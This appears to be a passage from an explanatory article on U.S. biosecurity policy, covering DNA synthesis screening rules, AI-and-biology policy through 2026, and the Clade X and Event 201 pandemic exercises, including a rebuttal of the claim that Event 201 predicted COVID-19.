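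Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the checks were not mandatory, and that even a mandatory system would leave ways for a capable person to obtain dangerous material undetected. The first objection depends on politics and could become out of date, but the second has become stronger since 2024. Monrad and colleagues, who have every reason to defend screening, now say that technical advances make the usual form of screening insufficient on its own, and that many current methods need updating because of progress in AI. They are developing better checks and remain optimistic about them, but are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes less robust.

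Screening is still worthwhile because it can stop less capable people and force others to take more difficult routes. Records of past orders can also help investigators trace a threat that screening missed. But screening is a single safeguard with known gaps, so it does not seem to justify leaving the most dangerous models unexamined.

### The Center's advice and the government's record

Cicero's colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security have raised similar questions with the government. The Center lists ten sets of comments to federal bodies between February 2024 and October 2025. Several went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. These included comments on two drafts of NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful AI models. In March 2024, the Center advised the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,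 part of the Commerce Department, on models with widely available weights. It commented on the government's planned AI Action Plan in March 2025, published a biosecurity guide to the finished plan that August, and responded to a request about AI regulation in October.

The list also includes testimony from December 17, 2025, titled "Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology". The list names neither the witness nor the submissions' authors, so these documents are better evidence of the Center's position than of Cicero's own.

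The government has moved away from mandatory rules for AI models since the *Science* proposal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, removing its requirement to report large biological models. Under the AI Action Plan, published that July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) is to evaluate advanced models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The plan did not give an agency the power to hold back a dangerous biological model, the central request in *Science*. In 2026, Pannu praised the center's work on biology but said she would like it to be properly funded and staffed.

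Data controls have made less progress. In the same interview, Pannu called them a new concept that policymakers might still take up. In late 2025, the White House announced the Genesis Mission, a plan to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. If some of those datasets include new functional data on viruses, the government will have to decide who can use them, whether or not it adopts the five levels.

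The government has done most on screening orders for synthetic DNA. In April 2024 it issued a framework that required recipients of federal life science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote compliance guides for DNA makers, which appear in its *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The AI Action Plan then called for enforcement instead of reliance on companies' own statements.

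The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must use NIST-verified screening systems, check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers and takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

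This is a substantial improvement, but the rules still apply only to recipients of federal money, a weakness that Cicero and her co-authors criticized in 2022 and again in 2024. Companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on available funding.

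Only Congress can extend the requirement to every supplier. In February 2026, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would set rules for gene synthesis. NTI identifies two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers all suppliers. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists the House bill as introduced on August 31 and now in committee. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for the next Congress.

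The delay comes despite support from industry. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces an open letter to Congress calling for mandatory screening. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize it, the signers include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of companies that make DNA. The DNA makers' support is more telling than the AI companies', because the DNA makers would have to do the screening. They would also benefit from a general rule, though, since it would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks.

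Melissa Hopkins, one of Cicero's colleagues at the Center, argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that conditions on access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. She also warns of deadlock in Congress and of companies gaining too much influence over the rules that govern them.

The Center also wants governments to use AI for defense. Its publications on this include *AIxBio: Opportunities to Strengthen Health Security*, listed in August 2024 and again in February 2026, and later work on genomic surveillance and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. The Center says that AI could speed up outbreak detection and vaccine development. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that these uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

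Pannu's account of COVID-19 suggests that AI could help most by shortening delays outside vaccine design. Researchers designed the mRNA vaccines on computers very quickly, but clinical trials, approval and worldwide distribution took much longer. Detection was also slow, because it still depends largely on doctors noticing unusual patients and ordering further tests after the common ones come back negative.

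## The pandemic exercises Clade X and Event 201

Before COVID-19, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security staged fictional pandemics to show officials where a real response would break down. It ran Clade X in Washington in 2018 and Event 201 in New York in 2019, both with money from Open Philanthropy. Eric Toner, a physician at the Center, led both teams. The Center's *Clade X* page lists Cicero among 21 other team members, and its *Event 201* page lists her among 13 who worked under the exercise leads. Neither page describes what she did.

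### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, players make decisions in a fictional crisis that the organizers script. The players are prominent people, many of whom have held jobs that matter in an epidemic. They face questions that real governments have left unresolved, in front of invited guests and a livestream audience, and the organizers publish recommendations afterwards. At Event 201, the organizers told the story through recorded news broadcasts and live briefings by "staff", then moderated a discussion of each problem.

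Toner described the exercises as "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*. He wanted policymakers and business leaders to see that a severe pandemic could disrupt a country as much as a national security crisis. Functional exercises have a different purpose, because participants do the work, such as moving stockpiled equipment or caring for pretend patients, instead of talking about it. Jennifer Nuzzo, who was on the Clade X team and later ran Brown University's Pandemic Center, told Stern in *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* that many failures during COVID-19 happened because the country had not practiced enough in this way.

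A tabletop exercise can expose gaps in plans and authority, because players discover them when they try to make a decision, but it cannot show how likely a pandemic is or how many people one would kill. The organizers invent the virus, and the death toll follows from what they assume about how it spreads, how severe it is and when a vaccine arrives. The Center now labels the inputs to both exercises as fictional. Toner called the Clade X scenario "quite plausible", but that was his judgment when he designed it, and the exercise did not test it.

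### Clade X

On May 15, 2018, ten people spent the day in a Washington hotel playing US leaders in a series of National Security Council meetings, where they advised a fictional president who never appeared. Tom Inglesby, the Center's director, played the national security adviser. Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, played the health secretary. Julie Gerberding played the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a job she had once held, and Representative Susan Brooks played herself.

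Business Insider's *A leading medical institution created a simulation* describes a scenario in which a new respiratory disease appeared in Frankfurt and Caracas. By the time the players first met, about a month later, it had infected more than 400 people and killed 50. The players eventually learned that a group called A Brighter Dawn had engineered and released the virus to return the world's population to pre-industrial levels. Toner's team based the group largely on Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995. Toner declined to explain how the team had worked out the virus's design, and said that a natural virus might require much the same response.

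Early on, the players had to decide whether to ban flights from Germany and Venezuela. Inglesby opposes such bans because containing an outbreak like Ebola in West Africa means moving people, laboratory equipment, medicine and food into the region, as he explained in *The Terrifying Lessons of a Pandemic Simulation*, a New Yorker article reposted by Arts House. But if the players decided against a ban, they would have to defend that choice to Congress and a frightened public. They also had to decide whether to send troops to Jordan, an ally that had asked for help with a major outbreak. Later they debated who should get a vaccine first once one existed. The options included starting with government officials, starting with children and pregnant women, and holding a lottery.

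In the exercise, the president repeatedly overrode the players' agreed advice for short-term political reasons, according to *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* (Sun, 2018). The players all wanted the federal response to be coordinated by a single senior official who ranked above the agencies and had influence with the president. The real White House had moved in the opposite direction a week before the exercise, when its top official for pandemic response left and John Bolton, the national security adviser, broke up that official's team in a reorganization.

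News reports gave two death tolls for Clade X, 150 million and 900 million, which refer to different moments. When play ended, 20 months into the scenario, the virus had killed 150 million people, about 2% of the world's population. Toner told Business Insider that such a disease could kill 900 million if efforts to develop a vaccine continued to fail. Some headlines left out that condition and gave 900 million as the result. However, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's press release, *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018), puts the 150 million deaths "within a year". Twenty months is probably right, since both news reports give it.

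The Center ended the day by proposing six goals for the United States. The country should be able to produce vaccines and drugs against a new pathogen in months instead of years, and should have a plan for using all its healthcare resources in a catastrophe. It should build a strong national public health system and a lasting global one, and prepare its national security agencies for epidemics. The Center also wanted an international strategy for research that increases pandemic risks.

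Cicero addressed risky research again in the 2022 *Science* article, which called for independent review of such experiments regardless of who funded them. The government has since chosen a blunter approach. Infection Control Today (2026) reports that a policy due to take effect in mid-November 2026 ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Several experts warned that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The Center wanted an international strategy, but this policy is a national rule about federal money, although it includes oversight of some international collaborations.

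### Event 201

The Center held Event 201 on October 18, 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. This time, many of the players came from business, including executives from Lufthansa, Marriott and UPS. Other players included George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA. The Center profiles fifteen players, although the World Economic Forum's *A New York simulation showed we weren't prepared for coronavirus* (2020) counts sixteen. The name comes from the roughly 200 epidemics that occur each year, with Event 201 being the one that becomes a pandemic.

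In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil. It spreads through the crowded, poor neighborhoods of South American megacities, and air travelers carry it to Portugal, the United States and China. Cases double every week in the first months, and no vaccine can be ready in the first year. After 18 months, 65 million people have died. The players had three and a half hours to discuss medical supplies, travel and trade, finance, and communication with the public.

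The three organizers then made seven recommendations:

1. Governments and companies should agree in advance how to use businesses' logistics, distribution and communication networks in a pandemic.
2. They should enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, so that poorer countries also receive supplies.
3. Countries and transport companies should keep travel and trade going, with better protection for transport workers.
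4. Governments should spend more on developing vaccines, treatments and tests, and on the capacity to manufacture them quickly.
5. Business leaders should recognize what a pandemic would cost them and press for better preparation.
6. International bodies such as the World Bank should give priority to limiting the economic damage.
7. Governments and media companies should develop ways to counter false information before the next pandemic.

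The organizers published the list on January 17, 2020, according to the press release, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020). The outbreak in Wuhan was public by then, but the text does not mention it. Footnotes in the full document, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020), give access dates of November 19 and December 5, 2019, for web pages, so at least some of the drafting evidently took place before China reported the outbreak.

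### The claim that Event 201 predicted or planned COVID-19

Several news outlets applied the exercise's fictional death toll to the new coronavirus. Snopes' *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* (2020) cites the Daily Mail, which reported that health experts had "predicted" 65 million deaths in a year, before later issuing a correction. On January 24, a week after the recommendations came out, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that it had made no prediction and that the inputs for its fictional virus were not similar to the real one.

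The mistake then grew into a conspiracy theory. *Plandemic: Indoctornation*, a film released that August, used the exercise to suggest that Bill Gates and health officials had known what was coming. PolitiFact found that it spread much less than the first *Plandemic* video, which had gone viral in May, and that Facebook and Twitter had taken steps to slow it. A later version of the theory appeared in the 2022 film *Died Suddenly*, which treated the exercise as a "prophecy". Logically Facts rated that version false.

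Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) confirmed that the exercise had taken place but found that its timing was no sign of secret knowledge. Coronaviruses had already caused the SARS and MERS outbreaks, which made them an obvious choice for a scenario. Earlier exercises had not been followed by similar outbreaks. Science Feedback compared the conspiracy theory to claiming that people who run hurricane drills cause hurricanes.

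The public record is much stronger evidence than the Center's denial, since anyone accused of planning a pandemic would deny it. The organizers livestreamed the event, modeled the disease largely on SARS, and had used a different kind of virus the year before. However, they made the confusion easier by telling the public that a global epidemic was "only a matter of time" and giving a precise death toll for a fictional one.

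### How the recommendations compare with COVID-19

Vaccines arrived faster than either exercise assumed. Fortune (2023) notes that American regulators authorized two COVID-19 vaccines within 11 months, about a tenth of the usual development time. In this case, that met the Clade X goal of developing vaccines in months instead of years. The government had committed to buying doses before it knew whether the vaccines would work, and it supported trials and manufacturing at the same time. But the program was temporary and covered only COVID-19. Scientists also had a head start from earlier work on SARS, so a vaccine for a less familiar virus could take much longer.

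The advice on travel is harder to judge. Stern credits the exercises with predicting that travel bans would be ineffective, which supports the recommendation to keep borders open. But experienced health leaders still disagreed about whether travel restrictions and school closures were justified in *Catastrophic Contagion*, a 2022 Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security exercise in Brussels that lists Cicero as a participant. That exercise simulated a deadlier disease that mainly affected the young.

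The organizers of Event 201 also seem to have underrated the value of behavior change. They blamed much of the economic harm in a pandemic on "counterproductive behavior", including actions that change what consumers do. But Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, estimate that behavior change and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 American lives, compared with a scenario without vaccines. People who avoided infection early could be vaccinated later, so the economic losses from closing a restaurant are easier to justify if the closure keeps customers alive until a vaccine is ready. Atkeson and Kissler argue that the size and duration of the behavioral response surprised modelers, who had relied on experience with influenza.

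The exercises did not anticipate that the United States would struggle with something as basic as providing diagnostic tests, though the Event 201 recommendations called for more investment in them. The CDC began shipping test kits on February 6, 2020, and within days laboratories found that they did not work. Other laboratories had to wait for permission to use their own tests. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who had taken part in a government exercise in 2019, recalled in Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* that simulations often overlooked laboratory testing.

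The same article, a reprint from *Nature*, faults the exercises for not anticipating leaders who reject expert advice. This is a little unfair to Clade X, whose president did reject it. But the players did not face a White House that sidelined its own public health agency, as four former CDC directors later accused the Trump administration of doing. The exercises also missed the spread of new variants and the political backlash against vaccines and masks.

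### Misinformation and the effect on policy

The most questionable recommendation from Event 201 is that media companies should put "authoritative messages" first and use technology to make sure that false ones are "suppressed". There was good reason to plan for false information, since Hamburg had warned during Clade X that officials could not assume people would listen to them. Soon after Event 201, false stories about the exercise itself spread quickly.

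But the recommendation does not specify who decides what is false, or what happens when the authorities are wrong. In early 2020 the Trump administration was telling Americans that the virus was less serious than public health experts believed. A platform that promoted official messages would have promoted that one too. That March, the World Economic Forum article listed closing borders among the "often unsubstantiated" decisions people were making out of fear, but health leaders were still arguing about travel restrictions two years later. Suppressing a claim that the exercise was a murder plot is much easier to defend than suppressing one side of that argument. By 2022, the Center was putting more emphasis on building trust in public health and helping people resist misleading information, which seems a better place to start.

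Critics also doubt that the exercises changed much. The Center took Clade X to congressional staff and the CDC, and CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* (2019) records another run in January 2019 with three members of Congress and two senior administration officials. Even so, the United States entered the pandemic without the White House office that might have coordinated its response. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development told Scientific American that biosecurity specialists had concentrated too much on vaccines and neglected the "middle game", the period after an outbreak escapes containment but before a vaccine exists, when a country needs enough staff to test people, trace their contacts and treat the sick. Clade X recommended a stronger public health system, but the discussion afterwards focused on vaccines, which are simpler to ask for.

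An earlier exercise, Dark Winter, appears to have had more influence. It simulated a smallpox attack and was held in June 2001, before the federal government committed to building a national supply of smallpox vaccine. Inglesby, who helped lead the exercise, thinks that it encouraged Congress to act, along with the memory of the terrorist and anthrax attacks that autumn. It is difficult to know how much the exercise would have achieved without those attacks.

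Taiwan's experience suggests that repeated practice may matter more than a single dramatic event. After SARS killed more than 70 people there in 2003, the government mapped out its emergency network and held outbreak exercises every year. By August 2020, Taiwan had recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19. The exercises don't fully explain the low death toll, because officials who had lived through SARS already had a strong reason to prepare.
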